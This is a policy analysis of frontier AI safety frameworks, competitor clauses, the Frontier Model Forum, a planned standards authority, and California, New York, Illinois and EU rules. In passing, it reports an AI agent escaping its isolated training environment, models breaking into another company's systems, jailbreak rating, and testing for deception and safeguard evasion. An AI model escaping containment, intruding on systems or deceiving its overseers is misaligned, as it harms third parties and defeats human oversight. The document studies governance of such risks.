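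Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its three scenarios applies. Karnofsky describes these clauses as a way to signal intentions and does not claim that they solve the coordination problem. He points out that companies find it hard to learn about each other's safeguards, and sometimes even about the abilities of models competitors use only internally. If Anthropic found strong evidence that its models would not cause a catastrophe through misalignment, he would expect it to publish that evidence or share it privately with other developers. The clauses would have more force if every company did this.

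OpenAI's response to Astra shows how publication can help raise standards. In August 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its models and estimated how much computing power this takes. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are significantly better than its own and it could introduce them at a similar cost. People outside the two companies can now ask whether OpenAI's monitoring meets both conditions, which they could not have done without the description and estimate.

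Independent audits could provide this kind of information regularly, but companies have not always welcomed them. According to Axios, New York legislator Alex Bores said OpenAI had tried to weaken or block plans for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Incident reports would help competitors learn from failures, but they would not show whose safeguards were stronger.

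OpenAI's latest proposal for a shared rule also lacks a way to check compliance. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that did not comply.

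OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Every developer can calculate it, but two companies' scores are comparable only if they test their models on the same text in the same way. Perplexity also measures general ability, so it indicates little about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, and someone would still have to inspect the safeguards.

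In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the essay that contains the proposal, Altman and Brockman describe competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power. They want to keep competition but set agreed limits on it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for collective action by companies, combined with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. Like the common floor in the example, this would let companies compete above a minimum standard, provided someone can check that they meet it.

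### Has any company used its clause?

No company appears to have formally invoked a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. The lack of an announcement from OpenAI is meaningful evidence of this, because its clause requires a public acknowledgment. It is weaker evidence for Google and Meta, where a competitor's model could influence an ordinary risk assessment without anyone outside the company noticing.

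OpenAI had an obvious occasion to use its clause in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Restricting the model slowed OpenAI's research, and Anthropic had already released capable cyber models, at least to selected partners. But OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and its announcement did not cite competitors as a reason to loosen its requirements. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

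OpenAI paused again in September, after an AI agent escaped from the isolated environment where the company was training it. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and later said it had done so "at a real competitive cost".

Both pauses count against Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would significantly slow its development on its own because of a policy like these. They don't refute it, because security incidents prompted much of the stopping and OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after finding that it might be Critical. Still, that quick release suggests that a company can stop some of its work for a few weeks and remain competitive. Anthropic's argument is more convincing for a pause that lasts years than for one that lasts a month.

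Counting how often companies use these clauses would miss the clearest example of competitors affecting a company's promises. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of invoking an exception. A company that can revise its framework whenever its board agrees has little need for an escape clause, and a revision does not have to meet conditions like those in OpenAI's clause.

### Did other companies follow Anthropic down?

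GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments, especially to pausing, without adding transparency in return. The fear was reasonable because many companies had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but what companies have done since then has mostly contradicted it.

Google raised its recommended security and added a lower tier of thresholds in April. OpenAI has kept its written promise to halt development at the Critical level, although it interpreted the promise loosely in Astra's case. In September, OpenAI called for structured safety documents, which resemble the strong arguments for safety that Anthropic had moved to its list of industry-wide recommendations. The two companies now agree on the kind of evidence they want, but they have not fully committed to producing it, and OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim.

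The main exception is xAI, which dropped its numerical limits in 2026. Nothing links this to Anthropic's rewrite, and xAI had shown few signs of following Anthropic's policy closely.

Anthropic's change may still have put pressure on OpenAI to loosen its safeguards. OpenAI tightened them after its models broke into another company's systems, and that incident could have hidden the pressure. OpenAI is still working on a new framework. If OpenAI drops the promise to halt and cites competitors as the reason, GovAI's fear will have come true, though late. Keeping the promise and stating more clearly when work may resume would be good evidence against that fear.

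The evidence that strong standards raise other companies' standards is also mixed. OpenAI copied Anthropic's paired reports in 2025, and three companies took similar precautions against biological misuse that year. GovAI hoped that other companies would also adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps, but neither has become common practice. Anthropic paused general releases about three months after OpenAI's first pause. The timing is consistent with the idea that one company's restraint makes another's easier, but it doesn't show that OpenAI influenced Anthropic's decision.

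### Weak standards that survive and weak standards that spread

A weak standard survives when a developer keeps selling or releasing models without strong safeguards and customers keep using them. It spreads when a more careful company lowers its own standards in response. In either case, safeguards can fail to protect the public, and a common minimum standard has to cover developers that lack frameworks. If weak standards are spreading, the minimum also has to keep leading companies from lowering their standards.

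There is good evidence that developers can operate without a safety framework. Eight notable developers had none when last checked, and most of them release open-weight models. One of the eight, Mistral, is building a model for banks left without access when Anthropic restricted Mythos, so one company's caution can create a business opportunity for another.

Customers who choose a model from a developer without a safety framework may be looking for something cheap that they can adapt, rather than for weak safeguards. A food delivery company has little use for advice on pathogens and may never notice whether a model would refuse to give it. Such customers therefore put no pressure on developers to add protection. A developer without a framework can gain users just by offering a good product at a low price.

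Weak safeguards that survive at one company could still spread to others. Suppose a third company in the worked example, Cedar, releases an equally capable open-weight model with no safeguards. Ninety of the 100 attackers use it and succeed, while five use Alder's model and five use Birch's. About 95 attacks now succeed each year. If Alder weakens its safeguards so that they block 30 percent of attacks instead of 90 percent, the total rises by only 3, compared with 12 before Cedar's release.

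Alder could much more easily argue that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also remain more protective than Cedar, as OpenAI's clause would require. Each careful company could make the same argument, and each would be roughly right about its own effect. Once they had all lowered their safeguards, restricting Cedar's model later would achieve much less, because attackers could turn to the other companies' models.

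As far as outsiders can tell, the leading companies have not yet done this. OpenAI and Google have an advantage because their biological thresholds use fixed baselines, so a model like Cedar's would not change whether their own models counted as dangerous. But it could change how much protection they thought those models needed.

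## What industry forums and standards bodies have agreed

Competing developers are less likely to push one another to weaken safeguards if they can agree on a minimum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, giving leading American developers a place to do that. Its members have agreed on which dangers a framework should cover and how thresholds should work, but not on where to set any threshold. The formal standards bodies have long experience with risk management but very little with frontier models. In September 2026, three of the Forum's founders were planning another body, partly because neither the Forum nor the standards bodies had produced a shared test.

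### How the Frontier Model Forum works

The Frontier Model Forum's founders promised to advance technical evaluations and benchmarks and invited other frontier developers to join, according to a copy of their announcement at Longterm Wiki (2023). Amazon and Meta joined on May 20, 2024, according to the Forum's chronology, bringing the membership to six. The Forum listed the same six members in 2025. The list did not include the other six companies with published frameworks (xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, G42 and Naver) or any of the eight notable developers without one. The Forum's members all have frameworks, so it has no power over the companies that don't.

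The Frontier Model Forum has workstreams on biology, cyberattack, nuclear risk, security and the frameworks themselves, and publishes issue briefs and technical reports. Its reports on frameworks mostly survey members' policies, describing what they have in common and what remains unsettled. Members don't have to change their policies as a result.

### What the members agreed about thresholds

The most relevant report in the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* series covers identifying risks and setting thresholds. It lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: the model must add to the danger, the harm must be large, there must be a credible path to it, and it must be sudden or irreversible.

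The Forum sees a consensus emerging around three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behavior, which includes misaligned models and automated AI research. The consensus is loose, since the Forum reports only that every member covers at least two of the three.

Members also use two kinds of threshold in a similar order. The first describes an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. The second determines whether the company may release the model, or train it further, once it has added those safeguards. Alder's model crosses the first threshold when it learns to coach biology graduates through making a virus. Alder then adds filters and applies the second threshold by asking whether the remaining risk is low enough. The distinction is useful because two companies can agree about what a model can do and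 still disagree about whether to release it.

The Forum did not set a threshold for how much harm counts as catastrophic. It notes that developers have no standard definition of catastrophe, and gives "tens of billions of dollars" as an indication of large-scale economic damage. OpenAI's economic threshold for severe harm is higher, at hundreds of billions. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion would therefore be catastrophic by the Forum's indicative figure but fall below OpenAI's economic threshold.

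It also left each company to choose its baseline. The table shows how the Forum described its members' choices in 2025.

| Company | What it compared its model or safeguards with | Could a rival's release change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | the world of 2023 when judging capability, but other developers' protections could affect the safeguards it required | only for safeguards |
| OpenAI | a rival's similar model with weaker protections, if OpenAI chose to adjust its safeguards | only for safeguards |
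| Google | widely available models with similar abilities, when setting security | for security |
| Microsoft | tools and information available now, including open-weight models | yes |
| Amazon | other public research and existing tools | yes |
| Meta | existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | yes |

For half the members, then, a careless release by another company could make their own next model look less dangerous. The Forum calls the cumulative effect "risk creep". It also says that fixed baselines could hold back a careful developer while others carry on, and that companies may be unable to sustain them without industry-wide standards.

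As a solution, it proposes that developers commit to safety standards as strict as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible. Whether this would help depends on what counts as the baseline. If Alder stops 90 percent of attacks, Birch 10 percent and Cedar none, a baseline set at Alder's level would require large improvements from the other two, but one set at Cedar's level would require no changes.

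The report has had little visible influence on later frameworks. Google still uses its Critical Capability Levels, and Meta still rates models High or Critical. Meta has moved toward a firmer baseline for biological weapons, now comparing its models with existing tools that don't use general-purpose AI, but the Forum had not recommended one baseline over another. The four features closely resemble criteria that Meta and OpenAI had already published, so the Forum seems to have taken its language mainly from the companies' policies.

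### Sharing threats and rating jailbreaks

On March 28, 2025, the Forum announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models and threats to them. It published an update in February 2026. If Alder discovers a trick that gets past its filters, Birch may be able to fix the same weakness before an attacker finds it, even if the two companies have different thresholds. The agreement helps less with the matching clauses in the last section, because a company can't judge how well a rival's safeguards work as a whole from one reported flaw.

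A more ambitious agreement came in 2026, when the Forum released a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the scale covers only cyberattack and combines scores in four categories:

- how much capability the attacker gains;
- how wide a range of capabilities the jailbreak unlocks;
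- how easily someone can use it;
- how easily someone can discover it.

Suppose one jailbreak gets a model to explain a common type of software flaw and spreads widely on social media. Another gets it to write working attacks on bank systems, but takes an expert a month to find. The second scores higher on capability but lower on ease of discovery. Without a common scale, Alder might spend a week on the famous one while Birch worked on the dangerous one, and both could report that they had dealt with a serious jailbreak.

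The jailbreak rating scale is an agreement about measurement, which is rarer than agreement about risks. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings track real differences in danger. If they don't, companies will be using the same terms for inconsistent judgments. Version 1.0 is preliminary and open for public comment until December 21, 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI provided statements of support for the launch, but Meta did not. The Forum presents the scale as a way to set priorities, and a high rating does not by itself require anyone to withdraw a model.

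### The planned standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

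The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model above certain scores would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Evaluators would test them for cyber and biological dangers, deception and attempts to get around their safeguards. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would revise the tests about every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown.

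This proposal would go well beyond the Forum's reports. All frontier developers, including foreign and open-weight ones, would face the same tests and, eventually, the same consequence for failing. Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed on independent testing before release and on an American-led body that could certify compliance and limit access to dangerous systems.

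The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The effort stalled over the summer after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

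Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already discussed an AI safety standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and appears not to have launched by early December.

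Its planned work includes supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, and certifying auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. This could do more for convergence than anything the Forum has published, because someone other than the company would define what a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" requires.

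But the founders have left the hardest parts undecided. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out the body's enforcement powers. The working group was also split over whether the body should test models itself or leave that to the government's testers, whom some members considered under-resourced. 李 reported that the first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta or many open-weight developers, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. With that scope, the body would begin with three companies that already have fairly complete frameworks and leave out the companies whose weak standards are most likely to persist.

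### How formal standards come about

Formal standards take longer to produce, and the process gives more people a say. The international bodies ISO and IEC, which have a joint committee for AI, publish standards that committees of national delegations draft, discuss and vote on. A new ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while IEC's review periods range from three to twelve years, according to Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*.

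Europe's counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, also have a joint AI committee. It has worked mainly on standards that support the European Union's AI Act, chiefly for high-risk uses such as hiring. The European Commission wanted those standards by spring 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. For general-purpose models, the EU turned to a code of practice instead.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, develops its guidance through public drafts and comments, and companies may use or ignore it. At the start of 2021, Congress asked NIST for a framework for managing AI risk. NIST published it in January 2023 and added a supplement on generative AI in 2024.

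All of this was too slow for frontier models. In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues found that existing AI risk standards predated general-purpose AI, and they directed their advice at future standards. A committee that started work that month and took the usual three years would publish in late 2028. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in little more than three years.

### Frameworks compared with risk management standards

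Ziosi and colleagues, a group of 23 led from the University of Oxford, examined what company frameworks and international standards could take from each other. They read the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside several standards, mainly ISO 31000, on general risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. The group also drew on a guide to safety in standards and on ISO 14971, for medical devices. They compared the documents at each stage of risk management but did not score them.

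The two traditions overlap considerably. Both assign responsibility for risk, look for dangers, judge how serious they are, act on them and revise the process. The table shows where each covers less.

| Stage | What standards require and frameworks often leave out | What frameworks include and standards rarely do |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | enough staff and money, and continual improvement | incident reporting and outside testing |
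| Criteria for acceptable risk | reasons for each limit, tied to likelihood and severity | thresholds for particular dangerous abilities |
| Finding risks | a thorough search, including the limits of what the company knows | a specific list of catastrophic risks |
| Analyzing risks | several methods, combined into an estimate of risk | early signs that trigger deeper testing |
| Judging the result | a record of how the company weighed the evidence | fixed options such as releasing a model or stopping development |
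| Reducing risks | a plan for carrying out the safeguards | AI-specific measures such as misuse filters and staged release |

The most serious gap is the missing link between test results and risk. Suppose Alder's model answers 70 percent of a set of hard virology questions. Under its framework, Alder checks whether that score crosses a threshold and, if so, adds safeguards. Under ISO 31000, it would also have to estimate what the score implies about the likelihood of an attack and the damage it would do. It would then compare that estimate with a limit it had set and justified beforehand, and repeat the comparison after adding safeguards. Without those steps, nobody can tell whether Alder's thresholds for biology and cyberattack represent similar amounts of risk, or whether one allows a hundred times more than the other.

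In aviation, which has an explicit limit, aircraft designers must keep failures that would prevent safe flight and landing below one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can work with such a number because they know how often parts fail, but AI developers have no comparable record for biological attacks. Ziosi and colleagues would accept either a qualitative or a quantitative limit, but they want companies to explain their choice and how they handled the uncertainty, which any company could do now.

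The medical device standard also lets a manufacturer rely on its analysis of an older device, but only after checking systematically how the differences could create new hazards. AI companies often assess one model by comparing it with another, as Anthropic did when it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. A similar rule would require a company to list the differences between the two models and explain why none of them mattered.

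Safety standards also rank protective measures. The safest is to design the hazard out, followed by guards around it and then warnings to the user. For a language model, the closest equivalent to designing the hazard out may be removing dangerous material from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found this promising for complex dangers such as weapons development, though developers struggle to remove every instance from large datasets. Company frameworks rely more on refusals and filters, which are closer to guards. Under a standard that kept this order, companies would be expected to explain why they had not started with the training data.

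Ziosi and colleagues' comparison covered only what companies published, and a company may do a thorough analysis in private. They also chose some of the most established frameworks, so the industry as a whole probably falls further short. Some of the gaps have since narrowed. Four months later, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, which must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards.

Standards would not remove every disagreement. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the medical device standard defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Two companies could therefore each follow a respectable standard but have different ideas of what they are measuring.

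### Whether to standardize now

The best reason to wait is that early standards can preserve bad methods. Anthropic abandoned its sixfold safety margin after 13 months. If a standards committee had adopted the margin in September 2023 and left it unchanged until a five-year review, every company would have had to use it until 2028. Companies have also learned a lot from each other's different approaches. OpenAI would have had less to borrow from Anthropic and Meta if all three had started from one template.

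The science of testing AI models remains unsettled. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* pointed out that models outgrow benchmarks, that test results often lack a statement of uncertainty, and that a certificate from one date is weak evidence about a system that keeps changing. Its three contributors include the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer and NIST's former chief AI advisor.

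Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding what they are and whom they protect. Cohere has an interest here, as its own framework is the least complete of the twelve, but his objection still has merit. A rule requiring a large in-house testing team would cost Google little and might shut out a start-up whose model was just as safe. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier partly answers this objection, as long as the incumbents don't decide where the frontier begins.

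People who want a minimum standard now can reply that the science may stay unsettled for years while models become more dangerous. The Council's contributors treat the open questions as design requirements rather than reasons to delay. They would separate writing safety specifications from testing and fund the specifications entirely from outside the industry, though AI companies could still fund shared testing equipment. This arrangement would not make the specifications correct, but it would meet much of Gomez's objection. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* adds that many of the parts already exist, including the government's pre-release tests of models.

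Waiting for practice to mature also carries a risk. If companies cannot sustain strict baselines alone, as the Forum warned, they may weaken their stricter practices before a standard can draw on them.

I find the case for waiting persuasive for test methods but much weaker for duties. A benchmark chosen today may be useless in a year, but some duties will not go out of date: naming the person who can stop a release, giving reasons for a threshold, letting an outsider test the model, and keeping a record of the decision. A standards body could set duties like these now and revise the tests every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, which would mean 20 updates in one five-year ISO cycle. Companies could still reach different verdicts on the same model, but it would be much easier to see why.

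### What happened with American brokers

The planned authority is modeled on FINRA, which oversees securities brokers. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of securities dealers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and police their own members. Membership was legally optional, but members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so most dealers had good reason to join. In 1983 Congress required nearly all dealers to join an approved self-regulatory body. FINRA took over this work in 2007 and can fine brokers or expel them from the business.

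The standards hardened because a government agency supervised the association from the beginning and staying outside was expensive. The planned AI authority has neither advantage so far. An AI company that declined to join would lose some prestige but could still sell its models. Customers might change that by refusing to buy from uncertified developers, and insurers might by charging those developers more, but someone would first have to persuade them that the certificate meant something.

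Financial conflicts of interest are another weak point in the comparison. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, and the Council's contributors see this as the closest parallel to AI companies paying for their own evaluations. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry, but the contributors note a concern that those representatives can drift toward the industry's view over time. The problem would be worse in AI, where the three companies founding the body employ many of the experts.

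Fraud and bad advice by brokers produce complaints and losses every year, so examiners can find out which rules work. An AI standards body would be trying to prevent disasters that have not happened, using tests that nobody has been able to check against a real one. Its findings could also be dangerous, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power grid could be very useful to a foreign army, while an examiner's file on a broker is of little use to one. The body would have to keep some of its best evidence secret, even from the companies that most needed to learn from it.

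## What laws require, and how far they make frameworks alike

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to have a safety framework. The European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice have a similar effect. These laws largely specify which dangers a framework must cover but mostly let companies set the thresholds. In late 2026, members of Congress and some of the companies proposed giving the government a larger role in setting them.

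*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research organization CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026. They are six state bills, the EU code, the Seoul commitments and transparency rules that Anthropic suggested. Four measures appear in all nine: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it, assesses the risks of its models and acts to reduce them. CSIS found much less agreement about which models the rules should cover, which dangers count and how bad the harm has to be.

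Much of the influence ran from companies to governments. California's legislators wrote into their law that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. CSIS found that the most demanding bills failed while those close to existing practice passed. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and legislators left that requirement out of the newer bills.

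Some people also worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of another of the code's groups and co-wrote the California report that informed the state's next law. The four shared measures are therefore weak evidence that laws made frameworks alike. A better test is whether any law made a company include something it would otherwise have left out.

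### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

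The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of model weights and internal use of its models. Another of the ten is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so any standard that the planned industry authority produces would fall under this requirement. But each developer chooses its own thresholds. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

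Alder's detailed framework and Birch's promise of "appropriate safeguards" would both be lawful. But Alder would break the law if it released its model a day before its outside testers finished, while Birch could probably release an equally dangerous model with a weak filter legally.

SB 53 sets the size of the harm that thresholds must address. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would be large enough to count under SB 53 but would fall well short of severe harm as OpenAI's voluntary policy defines it. The law also gives numbers where Google and Meta use only words such as "severe" and "significant".

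The law also sets a firmer baseline than some companies do. A developer may disregard the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Alder can therefore count less risk if a textbook already explains a step in making a virus, but not if only a rival's chatbot does. This exclusion could make assessments more consistent among companies whose own baselines shift with rivals' releases. But it covers only information, not attacks that a model carries out itself.

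California requires developers to report only some accidents. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Legislators limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Nobody appears to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so California's definition would probably have covered the break-in only if the models had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

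### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, ended up close to SB 53. CSIS reports that the act's final version uses the same thresholds for computing power, revenue and deaths. Legislators removed the first version's requirement for outside evaluation and its protections for whistleblowers. New York gives developers less time to report an incident than SB 53 does, 72 hours in most cases.

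Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, requires third-party evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used a third-party evaluator. A mandatory evaluation could have revealed that Birch left its model's refusals switched on during a test of dangerous abilities. But evaluators can still reach different verdicts on equally capable models if they choose different tests or apply each company's own threshold.

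### The European Union's code of practice

The AI Act's four main duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models are to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broadly worded, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out what they involve. Signing the code is optional, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

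Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers severe risks. Meta refused to sign any of it, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Mistral never published the framework it had promised at Seoul, but the code it signed requires one for any model in the Act's top tier, although the public may see only a summary.

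The code also requires more than SB 53 does on thresholds. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. xAI's voluntary policy leaves its "risk tiers" undefined, so xAI would need to define them somewhere to comply.

Measurable thresholds can still differ between companies. One company might set its threshold at doubling a biology graduate's chance of making a virus, and another at a tenfold increase. An auditor could check either one, but a model that made success five times as likely would cross only the first.

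The code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. CSIS describes a heated argument over this provision. Industry objected that it went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio and others insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

The table shows how much each regime settles at the four levels of agreement.

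| Regime | Risks | Thresholds | Measurement | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | weapons, cyberattack and other crimes without human oversight, loss of control | the company's own, tied to a fixed size of harm | the company's own tests | the company must follow its own rules |
| New York | much the same | much the same | the company's own tests | much the same |
| Illinois | much the same | much the same | outside evaluation required | much the same |
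| EU code | adds large-scale manipulation and other risks to society | the company's own, but measurable | outside evaluation, with exceptions | the company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable |

The regimes also cover different numbers of companies. The EU's top tier starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European AI Office can add a smaller model it considers dangerous. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the American limit, all from OpenAI and xAI, and about fifteen more above the European one. The real number is probably higher, because developers seldom disclose how much computing they used. Anthropic had no model above the American limit in that count but has still prepared a document for SB 53.

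### Separate documents for the law

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a compliance document that explains how its practices line up with SB 53 and the EU code. Manipulation is the best example of a law widening what a company covers. The EU code requires signatories to address this risk, and OpenAI's compliance document covers it, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its voluntary policy 13 months earlier.

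Anthropic is in a similar position on cyberattacks. SB 53 requires frameworks to address catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but the company also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

The law has therefore set a limited shared minimum by requiring a second set of documents that cover much the same dangers, but the voluntary policies differ as much as before. Readers can now expect OpenAI to have assessed manipulation, though OpenAI and Google may still delay a release at different levels of that danger.

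When a developer has two documents, it is also unclear which promises the law enforces. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. If that means only the compliance document, the requirement would cover OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level only if OpenAI had repeated it there. A developer that makes a material change to its legal framework also has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Anthropic would have had to publish a justification for dropping cyber operations from its voluntary policy only if that policy counted as its framework under SB 53.

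The law may also cover promises in voluntary policies, because it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. A company that publicly promised to halt while privately planning to carry on might break this rule. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that sincerely meant to halt and later changed its mind would probably not be in violation.

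### Do penalties make companies promise less?

A law that punishes companies for breaking promises gives them a reason to promise less. Alder's lawyers might well advise it to replace "three outside teams must fail to break the refusals" with "we will conduct appropriate testing". That would remove the legal risk without improving anything. It would also make Alder's policy more like Birch's, but this convergence would be undesirable because it would come from making a commitment vaguer.

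California's fine is too small by itself to explain much of companies' caution. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes. In the earlier example, Alder could save $75 million a year by weakening its safeguards. A single $1 million fine would hardly affect that decision, even if Alder were certain to pay it.

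The EU can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. If Alder's revenue were $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $150 million, and Alder would lose money by weakening its safeguards if it expected at least an even chance of the full fine. Larger fines make companies more careful to keep their promises, but also more cautious in making them, unless the law dictates some of the content. The EU code dictates some of it by requiring measurable tiers, so a signatory cannot avoid the risk of a fine just by being vague.

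It is hard to tell whether American law has already led companies to promise less. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise to pause, and xAI dropped its numerical limits in the same year. But Anthropic cited its rivals' behavior instead, and OpenAI has kept its promise to halt. If fear of liability were the main cause, OpenAI should have had much the same reason to retreat. Separate compliance documents may have eased the pressure, since a company can put cautious wording in its compliance document and its ambitions in its voluntary framework.

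### California's first year

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's remark that the bill he signed "does a little, not enough".

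The public has little evidence yet for judging enforcement. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will report on incidents each year, but its reports will combine cases and omit companies' names. Developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months, but legislators kept these confidential. The state could learn that one company's internal testing is much weaker than another's without the public finding out.

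*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a group led by Scott Singer, makes the case for this approach. Governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they act too late. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, but it makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some means to check it. Later laws can then draw on what California learns. METR made a similar argument for the voluntary policies in 2023, but companies could abandon those policies.

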